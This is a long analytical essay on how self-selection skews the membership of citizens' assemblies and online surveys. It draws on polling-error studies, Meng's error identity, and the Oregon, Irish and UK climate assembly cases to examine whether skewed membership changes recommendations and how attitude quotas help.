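Researchers at the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American organisation, tested whether better weighting could fix such errors (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018, *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*). Three companies filled the same demographic quotas and interviewed more than 30,000 people who had signed up to take online surveys. The researchers then compared the answers with 24 benchmarks from high-quality government surveys, on subjects such as voting, health insurance and household size.

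Before weighting, the answers were wrong by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Weighting by age, sex, race, education and region reduced this to about 7.6. Adding four traits related to politics (party identification, ideology, voter registration and whether people were evangelical Christians) cut the average error by a further 1.4 points. The best combination of traits and methods brought it down to 6 points, about 70% of the original error.

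The choice of statistical method mattered much less. The simplest method, raking, adjusts the weights repeatedly until the sample matches the population on each trait. More elaborate methods improved on it by at most 0.3 points. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people also had almost no effect on the average error.

Political traits helped most with questions about political engagement, such as whether people had voted. The average error on these questions was 22.3 points before weighting, 19.4 with demographic weights and 10.6 with political ones. Demographic weighting alone barely changed the samples' partisan attitudes. Adding the political traits lowered support for the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, from 51% to 46%, though there was no official figure to check which was right.

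Demographic weighting made the results on personal finances worse. The online samples had too many educated people and too many poor people. For example, the share of people in households that had received food stamps was 13 points too high. To correct the education imbalance, the researchers gave more weight to people with fewer qualifications. These people also tended to be poorer, so the weighting made the samples even less financially representative of the public. This may not be unusual. Mercer cites an earlier comparison by Gittelman and colleagues in which 12 of 17 online samples had larger errors after weighting.

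One of the biggest errors in the Pew test, which was online, was the share of people who said they had volunteered in the past year. It was 29 points too high before weighting. Pew Research Center (2012) found that people who volunteer are also more likely to agree to a telephone survey. *What Low Response Rates Mean for Telephone Surveys* (Keeter, Hatley and colleagues, 2017) found that the share of people who had taken part in a sports or recreation organisation was about 16 points too high, even after demographic weighting. Deliberative panels probably attract an even larger share of people who join groups, because they require several weekends of meetings with strangers.

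### How a small correlation produces a large error

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, derived an exact formula for the error in a survey. If $n$ people respond from a population of $N$, the difference between the average answer in the survey, $\bar{Y}_n$, and the true average, $\bar{Y}_N$, is

$$\bar{Y}_n-\bar{Y}_N=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\times\sigma$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the answer in the population. For a yes-or-no question it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the share of the population who would say yes, so it is never more than 0.5. The correlation between whether people respond to the survey and the answer they would give is $\rho$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation.

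The formula is an identity, so it holds for every sample, however people were recruited. It follows from the definition of a correlation. Let $R$ be 1 for everyone who responds and 0 for everyone else. Across the population, the covariance of $R$ and $Y$ is $\frac{n}{N}(\bar{Y}_n-\bar{Y}_N)$, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{\frac{n}{N}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of $R$ and $Y$ gives $\rho$, and rearranging gives the formula.

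When few people respond, the square root is large, so even a tiny correlation matters. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this by comparing three online surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The errors below are from mid-May 2021, after each survey's own weighting.

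| Survey | Typical number of responses | Weighted by education and race | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | No | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | Yes | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | Yes | 4.2 points |

The United States has about 255 million adults, so for the Facebook survey the square root is about 32. With $\sigma$ close to 0.5, a correlation of about 0.01 produces an error of 17 points. In a random sample of the same population, the correlation would typically be about 0.00006. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people.

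The Household Pulse, run by the US Census Bureau, is the closest parallel to an assembly that meets its quotas. In a March wave, people with no education beyond high school made up 14% of respondents. Weighting raised them to 39%, matching their share of the population, and brought racial groups close to theirs. The survey still overestimated vaccination by 14 points two months later. Bradley and colleagues suspect that Republicans and rural people were underrepresented, but the survey collected no data on party support because the law bars census agencies from asking about it.

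Axios-Ipsos did better mainly because of how it recruited people. Ipsos sends invitations to randomly chosen addresses and gives a tablet and internet access to panel members who have none. To separate recruitment from weighting, Bradley and colleagues reweighted one Axios-Ipsos wave using only age and gender, as in the Facebook survey's final weighting. The overestimate rose from 1 point to 2, at a time when the Facebook survey was 11 points too high. A small sample does not guarantee quality, though, as two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys also missed the official figure.

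The identity applies to volunteer pools too. In the invented example of worried graduates, 2.8% of the people invited volunteered, and 75% of the volunteers were worried, compared with 52% of the public. The square root is then about 5.9, so a correlation of only about 0.08 between worry and volunteering, which an organiser could easily dismiss, is enough to produce the 23-point gap.

For weighted results, $n$ in the formula is replaced by a smaller effective sample size, because unequal weights make some responses count for less. The correlation is then between people's answers and their weighted responses. In the invented pool, weighting by education reduces the correlation from 0.08 to about 0.04, but the square root rises from 5.9 to 7.1. The error falls only from 23 points to 15, the same skew that the education quota left.

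### Weighting by past vote

National polls of the 2020 US presential election had their largest error in 40 years. The final polls overstated Joe Biden's margin over Donald Trump by an average of 3.9 points. Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, found that the samples' demographics were not the main cause. Of the late state polls that described their weighting, 92% had adjusted for education. The researchers also reweighted polls to match the actual result, which hardly changed the demographic mix but required a larger share of Republicans.

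Clinton and colleagues found that weighting the 2020 polls so that respondents' reported 2016 votes matched the actual 2016 result did not fully correct them. To reproduce the 2020 result, they had to assume that Trump had done much better in 2016 among returning voters than those voters reported. One possible explanation is that the Trump voters who answered polls were less loyal to him than those who refused. The researchers could not test this because they did not know how the people who refused had voted.

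Many pollsters nevertheless adopted political weights. The polling firm Global Strategy Group analysed nearly 30,000 interviews after the 2020 election and blamed the polling error mainly on nonresponse, according to its *Improving Polling Accuracy in 2025 and Beyond* (2025). In June 2021, it began weighting by recalled presidential vote and by new questions about attitudes. This is the polling equivalent of an attitude quota, but the firm is promoting its own methods, so its account is weak evidence of how well they work.

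*Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (Pasek, Mercer and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence. In the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign, polls across all contests overstated the Democrats' margin by 2.7 points, compared with 4.6 in 2020. The researchers also obtained raw data from dozens of samples and weighted them all in the same way. Among samples with data on past votes, the average error in the Democrats' favour was 9.9 points before weighting, 5.1 with demographic weights and 3.4 when the 2020 vote was added. Across all samples, including those without past-vote data, the error was 8.6 points before weighting and 5.5 with demographic weights.

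Demographic weights removed between a third and a half of the error in 2024, compared with about a tenth in Pew's earlier test. The companies in Pew's test had already filled demographic quotas, which left less for the weights to correct. Race and education are also closely related to how Americans vote, so they predict votes better than they predict something like volunteering.

ABC7 New York's *2024 polls were accurate but still underestimated Trump* reported an early analysis that linked balancing on political traits to lower error. Pasek and colleagues found small and inconsistent differences between pollsters that did this and those that didn't, perhaps because firms that use political weights also differ in other ways. They warn that people misremember or misreport past votes, and that weighting to the previous election can hide real changes in the electorate.

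Polls had particular trouble with people who voted in 2024 but not in 2020. They underestimated the size of this group, which leaned Republican. The Citizens' Assembly on Brexit had a similar gap, with the right balance of Leave and Remain voters but only three non-voters. Pasek and colleagues also found that Republicans in Republican-leaning counties were less likely to appear in polls than Democrats in the same counties. A sample with the right number of people from those counties still misrepresented their politics, much as a quota for deprived areas can fill up with graduates.

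The gains from past-vote weighting may not extend to other attitudes. Pasek and colleagues point out that election pollsters have unusually good data for adjusting their samples, and that other polls cannot be adjusted as precisely.

### Where demographic weighting works

On many subjects, matching the census is enough. Keeter and colleagues compared Pew's telephone polls, in which about 9% of the people sampled took part, with the General Social Survey, a face-to-face survey in which 61% did. Over 25 years, the two differed by an average of about 1.5 points on the share of people identifying with each party. Their results for ideology and religion were also close. On 13 questions about demographics, lifestyle and health, the telephone polls differed from government surveys by an average of 2.7 points.

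In a second test in the same study, the researchers matched telephone numbers from one poll to voter records instead of comparing surveys. This gave them some information about people who had not responded. Supporters of the two parties were about equally likely to take part, but people who took part voted more often than those who did not.

This is compatible with the missing Republicans of 2020, because a 4-point error in the margin between two candidates can come from an error of just 2 points in each one's support. An error of that size can change who appears to be winning an election, but would barely be noticeable on an assembly. Errors were even smaller in the 2018 and 2022 midterm elections, at 0.1 and 0.6 points. Pasek and colleagues suggest that midterm electorates are easier to poll because they contain fewer marginal voters, who are hard to reach.

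Willingness to take part in ordinary American surveys seems to have little to do with party identification, though it is related to volunteering and political engagement. Keeter and colleagues add that civic engagement is only weakly related to most political attitudes, so a sample with too many civically engaged people can still have a fairly normal mix of opinions.

That is encouraging for a panel on a subject that few people feel strongly about, but less so for a climate assembly, because its invitation names the topic and people can decide whether to take part based on how they feel about it. Pollsters often prevent this by putting political questions in a general survey.

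### How a benchmark survey can hide a skew

These findings also affect how evaluators measure an assembly's skew, because they nearly always compare the assembly with another survey, whose respondents are volunteers too. Boulianne worries that the same people avoid both panels and polls. That worry is well founded for volunteering and political engagement, and the vaccination findings show that it can apply to other subjects.

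Suppose an evaluator compares the invented panel, which was 67% worried when the public was 52% worried, with a benchmark survey. The survey has the correct share of graduates, but worried people were 1.4 times as likely to answer it as others with the same education. It will show that about 60% of the public is worried, so the panel will appear 7 to 8 points too worried, about half the true difference of 15 points. On a panel of 100, the evaluator could reasonably attribute the smaller gap to chance, but the true gap would be hard to explain that way.

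If the survey attracted worried people as strongly as the assembly did, the measured gap would disappear. If the survey underrepresented them, it would exaggerate the gap. But engaged people tend to be overrepresented in both surveys and assemblies, so surveys are much more likely to underestimate gaps in political interest or community activity. In Luxembourg, the true gap in political interest between assembly members and the public was probably larger than the 19 points measured in surveys. The small differences between France's climate convention and national polls are also weaker evidence of a match than they appear, at least on questions where enthusiasm for the subject affects who responds. Comparisons of party support are safer, particularly where evaluators can use election results.

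High-quality benchmarks have some of the same flaws. Keeter and colleagues note that the government surveys they used have response rates of around 60%, and that people may give interviewers answers that make them look good. If people who refuse those surveys volunteer less than people who answer them, the official figure for volunteering is too high, and the online samples were off by more than the 29 points measured against it.

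Evaluators can check a benchmark survey by including a question with a known answer. If 85% of respondents say they voted in an election with 65% turnout, some are misreporting and the survey probably has too many voters. Since June 2021, AP-NORC, an American polling centre, has weighted its COVID-19 surveys to the official vaccination count, which removes the error on that question. Bradley and colleagues suggest also using the known error on one question to estimate possible errors on others. For a climate assembly, that would require an assumption about how closely concern about the climate is related to voting among people who never answer surveys.

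## Whether skewed membership changes the recommendations

The people who commission a panel mostly care about its recommendations, so a lean among the members matters in practice only if it changes what the panel recommends. Webb makes the strongest case that it does. From more than 700 deliberative processes in the OECD's database, Webb picked 17 on subjects that the public later voted on. They took place in Ireland, two Canadian provinces and several US states. Voters rejected the panel's recommendation in 10 cases, and in 15 the panel supported the progressive option more strongly than voters did. On average, the panels' support for that option was 25 percentage points higher.

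Webb blames self-selection, the way organisers frame the issue, and a form of groupthink in which discussion pushes members further towards the side they already favour. Only self-selection concerns who is on the panel, and it could account for many of the 25 points or very few.

### What the 17 votes can show

Webb's headline finding is that panels predict public votes worse than a coin toss. With only 17 cases, this is weak evidence, because coin tosses would fail to match the public vote in 10 or more cases about 31% of the time. The direction of the gaps is much harder to attribute to chance. If panels were equally likely to lean either way, at least 15 of the 17 would lean progressive only about once in 850 tries. That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the cases as independent, when some share a country and a design.

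The panels also differ widely from each other. The best-known American model, the Citizens' Initiative Review, began in Oregon and has been tried in four other states. In *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, Ársælsson and Gastil (2025) describe how a roughly random sample of voters spends four or five days on a measure already on the ballot, then writes a one-page guide for other voters. According to Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, Oregon's 2012 panels had 24 members each. Ireland's assembly on abortion had 99 members, who met over five weekends and wrote their own recommendations.

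Even a fair draw of 24 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so a gap of that size on one panel could easily arise by chance. Averaging over 17 panels removes most of this noise, but not the other differences between a panel's vote and a public vote.

It is obvious which option counts as progressive on abortion, but less so on a new electoral system. The progressive option is often the one that changes the law, and a voter who is unsure about a change can vote to keep things as they are. A panel that has spent months designing a reform is unlikely to do that. Some of the apparent lean to the left may therefore be a preference for change, which members could acquire on the panel whatever their politics.

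"Rejected" is ambiguous too. In British Columbia in 2005, about 58% of voters backed the electoral system that the citizens' assembly had proposed, but the proposal failed because the government had required 60%.

### Oregon's panel on prison sentences

Suppose a share $P_0$ of members support a proposal when they join and $P_1$ when they finish, while the public's support is $Q_0$ when the panel starts and $V$ at the vote. The gap between the panel and the voters is then

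$$P_1-V=(P_0-Q_0)+(P_1-P_0)-(V-Q_0)$$

The first bracket is the skew in membership. The second is how far members changed their minds, and the third is how far the public moved, either because of the campaign or because the ballot question was different. Webb's 25 points are an average of the left-hand side, which could be large even if membership were not skewed.

One of the first Citizens' Initiative Reviews shows how much the second bracket can matter. In 2010, an Oregon panel examined Measure 73, a proposal to lengthen minimum sentences for repeat sex offenders and require jail for repeat drunk drivers. A telephone survey that September put public support at 67–73%. The panel opposed the measure by 21 votes to 3, so 12.5% of its members supported it. Voters then passed it with about 57% in favor.

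The panel's final level of support was about 44 points below the voters' and 57 points below the public's in September. Even if members had started 20 points less supportive than the public, a severe skew, deliberation would still have to account for the other 37 points.

Voters who read the panels' statements moved the same way as the panelists. According to *Evaluation of the 2010 Citizens' Initiative Review* (2021), they became better informed about both 2010 measures and much less inclined to support either. These readers had not volunteered to spend a week on sentencing policy, so their reaction suggests that the arguments caused much of the shift. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a skewed panel could have written a skewed statement, and voters who choose to read the statements may be unusually open to persuasion.

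The second measure makes simple deference to the panel a less likely explanation. Measure 74 would have set up a licensed supply system for medical marijuana. Citizens' Initiative Review's *CIR Statements 2010 2018* (2021) lists 11 of the 24 panel members as opponents, so a narrow majority was in favour, yet readers turned against this measure as well. About 44% of voters supported it, 10 points fewer than on the panel. Chance alone can produce a gap of that size with 24 people, and two members changing sides would have reversed the panel's verdict.

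Most Oregon voters had not heard of the review and never saw its statements. The public vote therefore mainly measured what people thought without the panel's information, rather than what a more representative panel would have decided.

### Ireland's vote on abortion

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly considered the constitutional ban on abortion between November 2016 and April 2017. It recommended replacing the ban with a provision letting parliament legislate on abortion, and in 2018 voters removed the ban by 66% to 34%. People often cite this as proof that an assembly can anticipate public opinion. Webb counts it as another case of a panel leaning further than the public, because the assembly's winning margin was around 40 points larger than the referendum's.

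The case is useful because researchers measured members' opinions during the assembly. *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide* (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020) reports that the assembly met its quotas for sex, age, class and region but had too few opponents of abortion reform. Media coverage of abortion was rising sharply when recruiters went door to door and told people what the assembly would discuss. Recruiters also turned away anyone who had campaigned on the issue or planned to. Farrell and colleagues suspect that conservatives felt at odds with the national mood and stayed away.

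The organisers did not let the researchers ask about abortion until the third weekend. By then, 9% of members wanted to keep the constitutional position unchanged, compared with 23% of the public in a telephone poll from about the same time. The 14-point gap is about three times the standard error for the 88 members who answered.

Some opponents might have already changed their minds during two weekends of discussion, but answers to an earlier question suggest that most opponents had never joined. From the first weekend, the researchers asked whether the constitution in general should change, and the answers correlated strongly with views on abortion. Only 5% of members disagreed that it should change, compared with 22% of the public.

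Supporters of change were not clearly over-represented on either question. About 62% of both members and the public favoured abortion reform, while 54% of members and 52% of the public favoured constitutional change in general. Undecided people filled the seats that opponents would have held on a representative panel. The abortion question was worded differently for members and the public, so the match at 62% may be partly luck.

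In the equation above, the membership bracket is about zero, and in a simple before-and-after comparison the whole shift would appear to come from deliberation. This would be misleading, because undecided people are easier to win over than opponents. Farrell and colleagues found that the assembly became somewhat more liberal between the third weekend and the fifth, mainly because undecided members moved that way. The shift was statistically significant among the 74 members who answered at both points ($p=0.026$). Members without a degree were more likely to change their views.

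Reweighting can separate the two effects. For each starting opinion $s$, an evaluator finds the share $r_s$ of members with that opinion who finally voted in favour, then multiplies it by the share $q_s$ of the public who start with the same opinion. Adding these products gives the corrected result, $\sum_s q_s r_s$.

Webb's margin implies that about 86% of members ended up in favour of changing the constitution. The rough calculation below assumes that no supporter or opponent switched sides, so all the change in support comes from undecided members.

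| View in early 2017 | Members | Public | Ended in favour (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| For reform | 62% | 62% | 100% |
| Undecided | 29% | 15% | 83% |
| Against | 9% | 23% | 0% |
| Final support | 86% | 74% | |

On these assumptions, an assembly with the public's mix of opinions would have voted about 74% in favour. Self-selection would then explain 12 of the 20 points between the assembly and the referendum. If the assembly had also persuaded a third of the opponents who attended, the corrected figure would be about 81% and self-selection would explain only 5 points. Both estimates rely on that handful of opponents and assume that those who stayed away would have reacted in the same way. They also leave out any effect the absent opponents' arguments would have had on everyone else.

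The assembly's undecided members may also have been unusual. Between the poll and the referendum, national support rose from 62% to 66% and opposition from 23% to 34%. If nobody else had switched and everyone had voted, undecided people outside the assembly would have voted against reform by nearly three to one, whereas most of those inside came to support it. Deliberation could explain the difference, but it could also be that undecided people who accept an invitation are more open to reform than those who refuse.

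No plausible correction for skewed membership would turn the assembly's majority for changing the constitution into a minority. It is less clear that a more representative assembly would have backed such a liberal law. Members also voted on the reasons for which abortion should be legal, and 64% wanted it available without restriction. I-CONnect's *The future for citizens' assemblies in Ireland* calls the match between this figure and the 66% in the referendum "a striking correlation", but referendum voters were deciding a different question, whether to remove the ban and let parliament legislate.

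If self-selection added 12 points to the vote for unrestricted abortion, a better-matched assembly would have split about 52 to 48. With 99 members, chance alone could decide a vote that close. Journalists were surprised at how liberal the assembly had been, and a parliamentary committee then followed its recommendation when drawing up possible legislation.

Farrell and colleagues accept that not selecting members by their opinions on abortion was arguably a shortcoming, which future assemblies could fix. But they argue that the few conservative members, together with conservative witnesses and campaign groups, ensured that the assembly heard the case against reform. Hearing that case is enough for people who want panels to include every perspective, but it does less to justify treating the final percentages as an estimate of informed public opinion.

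### The two referendums of 2024

On 8 March 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional amendments that followed from a later citizens' assembly, on gender equality. Democracy International reports that 67.7% voted against widening the definition of the family and 73.9% against replacing a clause about women's duties in the home, with a turnout of 44.4%.

The referendum defeats divided researchers who had promoted Irish assemblies. Rory Carroll's Guardian article, reproduced in Equality by Lot's *Irish citizen assembly process terminates in rejection by referendum*, quotes Eoin O'Malley, a political scientist who helped set up a forerunner of the assemblies in 2011. O'Malley argued that people willing to give up weekends for such discussions often arrive with strong views, and that state-funded campaign groups had captured the process. David Farrell, who led the abortion research, denied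 this and blamed the government for changing the proposals.

In DemocracyNext's *What just happened in Ireland?*, Art O'Leary, chief executive of Ireland's electoral commission, explains that the assembly wanted to oblige the government to support people with caring responsibilities. The amendment on the ballot fell short of a legal obligation. People could vote No because they wanted much stronger support for carers or because they wanted the constitution left alone. The 73.9% No vote therefore does not measure opposition to the assembly's recommendation. DemocracyNext promotes assemblies and has an interest in this explanation, but O'Leary's account of the wording does not depend on that interest.

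The campaign was also short. According to Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024), both houses of parliament had passed the bills by 24 January, about six weeks before the vote. The commission, the electoral body O'Leary runs, started its public information campaign the next day.

Democracy International adds that an Irish Times poll pointed to Yes on both questions a week before the vote. If the poll was roughly right, many people changed their minds or stayed at home in the last few days, so the result is not evidence about the assembly's membership in 2020 and 2021. If the poll was badly wrong, it may have missed the same kinds of people that the assembly did. The government and opposition parties had both campaigned for Yes, so elected politicians judged the public mood no better than the assembly.

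O'Malley could still be right that the assembly was unrepresentative. Testing this would require the members' opinions when they joined, a poll of the public from the same time, and a public vote on the assembly's own wording. The abortion case is better evidence, despite its gaps, because it comes much closer to meeting these conditions.

### How a lean changes during discussion

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that like-minded groups tend to become more extreme as they talk, because members hear more arguments for the majority's side and those in the minority want to fit in. If this happened on most panels, even a small skew at the start could produce a large one in the recommendations.

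Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, tested the idea with 21 deliberative polls, in which participants discuss the issues in small groups. This gave them 2,601 combinations of a group and an issue. They put each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as neutral. If a group's average moves from $\bar{A}_1$ to $\bar{A}_2$, its polarisation is

$$P=(\bar{A}_2-\bar{A}_1)\,S$$

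where $S$ is 1 if the group started above 0.5 and −1 if it started below. A group that moves from 0.70 to 0.75 has a polarisation of 0.05. If it falls to 0.65 instead, the figure is −0.05.

Luskin and colleagues found that groups did not polarise strongly or routinely, and tended slightly in the opposite direction. Groups also did not generally move towards the initial views of their more advantaged members (men, the better educated and the better off). Members' opinions became only slightly more alike.

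The Finnish immigration experiment deliberately grouped like-minded people together. Farrell and colleagues report that its organisers found no systematic polarisation in these groups, and that opponents of immigration became more permissive. This suggests another source for Webb's gaps, since a panel could become more liberal without starting with a liberal majority. Some researchers think such shifts happen because deliberation itself favours liberal conclusions, while others think people simply become better informed.

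These results are reassuring about runaway groupthink, but they may not fully apply to citizens' assemblies. Participants in a deliberative poll normally answer a private questionnaire at the end and do not have to agree on anything, whereas members of a citizens' assembly negotiate and vote on joint proposals. Luskin and colleagues accept that collective decision-making may alter the effects of discussion.

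A panel's initial lean can persist even if discussion doesn't increase it. Suppose a panel starts 15 points more worried about the climate than the public, and good evidence would make any group 10 points more worried. The panel will finish 25 points above where the public started, and 15 points above where a representative panel would have finished. The slight moderation in the deliberative polls suggests that discussion might shrink that 15-point gap a little, but probably not close it.

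Organisers of large events could measure how much members' starting opinions affect their final ones. When they assign people to small groups at random, some groups start out more worried than others by chance. If these groups also finish more worried, starting opinions matter, and the remaining difference shows how much. A control group, like the one for America in One Room, would capture changes caused by news or a campaign instead of the event. Reweighting needs only a benchmark survey and a record linking each member's first answer to their final vote. Any assembly with secret ballots could do it if members agreed to use anonymous codes.

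### When a lean reaches the recommendations

Whether a lean in opinion that remains despite the quotas changes a recommendation depends on how close the vote is. Fabre and colleagues found only one French convention proposal that lacked majority public support, the lower motorway speed limit. That proposal had also passed the convention with less than 60% of the vote.

Under the 80% rule that Redman's panels use, the convention would have dropped it. This is one case, but it suggests organisers can treat a narrow vote on a panel with a known lean as a warning. They could publish the size of each majority beside the recommendation, so politicians know which ones a modest skew could have decided.

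A close vote is a sign that skewed membership may have changed the result, but it doesn't reveal proposals that a less committed group would have added, such as a cheaper measure that enthusiasts thought too timid to discuss. To find these, a commissioning body would have to run two panels with different mixes of opinion on the same question and compare their proposals as well as their votes.

### Whether the public accepts a skewed panel's advice

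Even if a skew leaves the recommendations unchanged, it could make the public less willing to accept them. Researchers in Luxembourg tested this during the country's 2022 climate assembly. They told survey respondents how well the assembly represented a particular group, such as people with a master's degree, and then asked how willing respondents were to accept its recommendations.

Learning whether the assembly represented people like them fairly made little difference, on average, to people's willingness to accept its recommendations. It mattered mainly when it contradicted what they already believed. Sceptics became more willing to accept the recommendations after learning that the assembly represented people like them fairly, but news of a skew did not affect them, presumably because they had expected one. Supporters became less willing to accept the recommendations when they learned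 of a skew.

An organiser who publishes figures showing that a panel differs from the public therefore risks losing some supporters without winning over critics, while figures showing a good match might persuade a few sceptics. This gives organisers a motive to report only the traits on which the panel matches the public, usually the ones with quotas. Omitting the rest is risky, though, because critics may raise them anyway. Several articles in the Luxembourg press had already called the assembly unrepresentative.

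People took part in the experiment before the assembly had finished its recommendations, so they had little except the process to judge it by. Other experiments have found that people judge a panel mainly by whether they like its proposals, so a skew may have an even smaller effect on acceptance once the proposals are public. Survey respondents also have to read about the membership, whereas many people never hear that an assembly is taking place.

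Acceptance matters less when a panel's job is to inform voters, not to tell them what to do. Ársælsson and Gastil pooled experiments on 13 Citizens' Initiative Reviews, with more than 10,000 registered voters. Voters randomly assigned to read a panel's statement were better at telling true claims about the measure from false ones than voters who saw the official guide or nothing. The gains were similar across many groups, but slightly smaller for racial and ethnic minorities and for some income brackets. Lower faith in deliberation did not explain these differences.

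## What happens when organisers balance attitudes directly

An organiser who expects a skew in a particular opinion can set a quota for that opinion. A less contentious option is to balance a trait correlated with it. For opinions on climate change, party support is an obvious choice, and in September 2026 Kalayci and colleagues published a test of how well it works.

### Party as a proxy for climate concern

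The researchers asked 1,151 people in the UK about their demographics, party and level of concern about climate change, and treated them as a volunteer pool. They drew 250 panels of 40 under each of four sets of rules, using LEXIMIN whenever there were quotas. They then measured how far each panel's mix of concern was from the pool's, using the total variation distance. If $s_\ell$ is the share of the panel at concern level $\ell$ and $u_\ell$ is the share of the pool, the distance is

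$$\mathrm{TV}=\frac{1}{2}\sum_{\ell}\left|s_\ell-u_\ell\right|$$

The distance is the share of seats that would have to go to someone with a different level of concern for the panel to match the pool. The sum counts every misallocated seat twice, once at a level with too many people and once at a level with too few, so the formula halves it.

| Quotas used | Mean distance | Range of the middle 90% of panels |
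|---|---|---|
| None (random draw) | 0.0939 | 0.031–0.172 |
| Seven demographic traits | 0.0945 | 0.028–0.185 |
| Demographics and party | 0.0910 | 0.037–0.165 |
| Demographics, party and climate concern | 0.0353 | 0.015–0.060 |

On a panel of 40, a random draw put about 3.8 seats in the wrong place on average. Demographic quotas made no difference, and adding party lowered the figure only to 3.6. With 250 panels, each average is uncertain by about 0.003, so the first three rows are effectively tied. A quota for concern cut the error to 1.4 seats. Some error remained because the rules let each category be one seat over or under its target, and because 40 seats cannot match the pool's percentages exactly.

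Kalayci and colleagues repeated the test with panels of 20, 60 and 80 and with tighter and looser quotas. Concern quotas beat a random draw in every combination that could be filled. Demographic quotas, with or without a party quota, sometimes did better than a random draw and sometimes did worse.

Party failed as a proxy for concern even though the two are clearly related. The researchers found a Cramér's V of 0.261, which they call moderate, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Their counts for the five largest parties illustrate this relationship.

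| Party supported | Very concerned | Fairly concerned | Not very or not at all concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 69% | 30% | 1% |
| Labour | 45% | 45% | 11% |
| Liberal Democrat | 36% | 55% | 8% |
| Conservative | 27% | 48% | 26% |
| Reform UK | 15% | 40% | 45% |
| All respondents | 38% | 44% | 19% |

Most of the variation in climate concern is within parties. An organiser who fills a seat with a Reform supporter is slightly more likely to get someone who is concerned about the climate than someone who isn't. If a panel of 40 had exactly the right number of supporters of every party, the standard error of its share of very concerned members would be 7.2 percentage points, compared with 7.7 for a random draw.

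The experiment shows that party and demographics are poor proxies for concern, but it could not test whether quotas correct for self-selection. The researchers compared the panels with the pool they were drawn from, not with the UK population, so random panels matched the pool on average and differed from it only by chance. The respondents came from Prolific, an online platform for research surveys, and 61% of them had a degree.

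The party counts allow a rough estimate for a self-selected pool. If the 1,151 respondents were the whole public, and very concerned people volunteered at three times the rate of everyone else in the same party, the very concerned would make up 65% of volunteers, compared with 38% of the public. A perfect party quota would reduce their share of the panel to 62%, removing about 3 points of the 27-point gap. A party quota would therefore also do little to reduce bias, unless party affected volunteering independently of concern.

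### Which traits make people feel represented

In the same project, researchers asked which traits people care about in a panel member. Respondents saw pairs of invented candidates and chose the one who would represent them better. Each candidate had an even chance of matching the respondent on each trait, so the researchers could measure how much a mismatch on that trait alone reduced the chance of being chosen.

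Party mattered most for a general-purpose assembly. For a climate assembly, concern about climate change mattered most when the profiles left out party, but party mattered most when 576 other respondents saw both. Age and region generally came next, while disability and whether someone lived in a city, suburb or rural area mattered little. In the survey that showed both party and concern, a simple model using only the seven demographic traits predicted 60% of choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding party and concern raised this to 69%.

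Some demographic traits mattered much more to particular groups. In the general-purpose task, being from a different age group than the respondent reduced a candidate's chances by 21 percentage points among respondents under 30, but by 10 points among those over 60. Being of a different gender reduced them by 12 points among women and 5 among men. Very concerned respondents strongly preferred candidates who shared their level of concern, but fairly concerned respondents did not similarly object to candidates who were more concerned than they were. This difference may help explain why a climate assembly full of worried people doesn't trouble more of the public.

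One respondent wrote, "I couldn't care less about my representative's background", and wanted only someone with the same views. Another thought ethnicity, gender and disability were irrelevant to who represented them personally, but still wanted those groups to be present. This is close to Young's distinction between opinions and social perspectives, and an organiser could act on it by setting quotas for both attitudes and demographics. When the researchers asked the second group of respondents what else mattered, the most common suggestions were qualities such as listening and openness, which censuses do not record.

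These were choices between individuals, and people may judge a whole panel differently, as the small average effects in the Luxembourg experiment suggest. The findings are better evidence about what people mean by representation than about how much an attitude quota would raise public support.

### Concern quotas in the UK and Jersey

Climate Assembly UK took its targets for concern about climate change from Ipsos MORI's July 2019 poll. Members answered a question about their concern when they registered, and again in a questionnaire on the first evening. The assembly's report gives the registration answers, and *Annexes*, by Involve, the charity that ran the weekends, gives the later ones.

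| Concern about climate change | Public (poll) | 108 members, at registration | Members, first evening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very | 51.8% | 49.1% | 45.7% |
| Fairly | 33.2% | 32.4% | 42.6% |
| Not very | 9.3% | 14.8% | 10.6% |
| Not at all | 5.1% | 2.8% | 1.1% |

Climate Assembly UK chose 105 of its 110 members to match the population as closely as possible, and used the other five places to over-sample groups that were very small or likely to drop out. The pool had only four people who were "not at all concerned" about climate change, too few to fill that group's seats, so the organisers filled the rest with people who were "not very concerned". Because of the over-sampling, the two unconcerned groups together had about three more members than their share.

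By the first evening, concerned participants made up 88% of those who answered, 3 points more than in the poll. In Austria's Klimarat, which had no attitude quota, the equivalent gap was about 21 points. The countries, polls and questions differed, but the quota is the most obvious explanation for such a large difference.

The organisers also used the registration answers to plan seating, so that each table had a mix of views. One member, Chris from Oxford, had expected many passionate people and was surprised to meet others who denied that climate change was real. The quota controlled the mix of views only at the start. By the final session, 56% of those who answered were very concerned, up from 46%.

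Jersey, a self-governing British dependency, used an attitude quota with a much smaller pool. Its climate assembly of 45 people met online between March and May 2021. The Government of Jersey's *Final call to register for Climate Change Assembly* (2021) records 9,000 invitations and 420 registrations three days before the deadline. Only nine registrants, about 2%, were neither very nor fairly concerned about climate change. The target was 15%, which the organisers took from the same Ipsos MORI poll of the UK. On these figures, less concerned people registered at about one-eighth the rate of everyone else.

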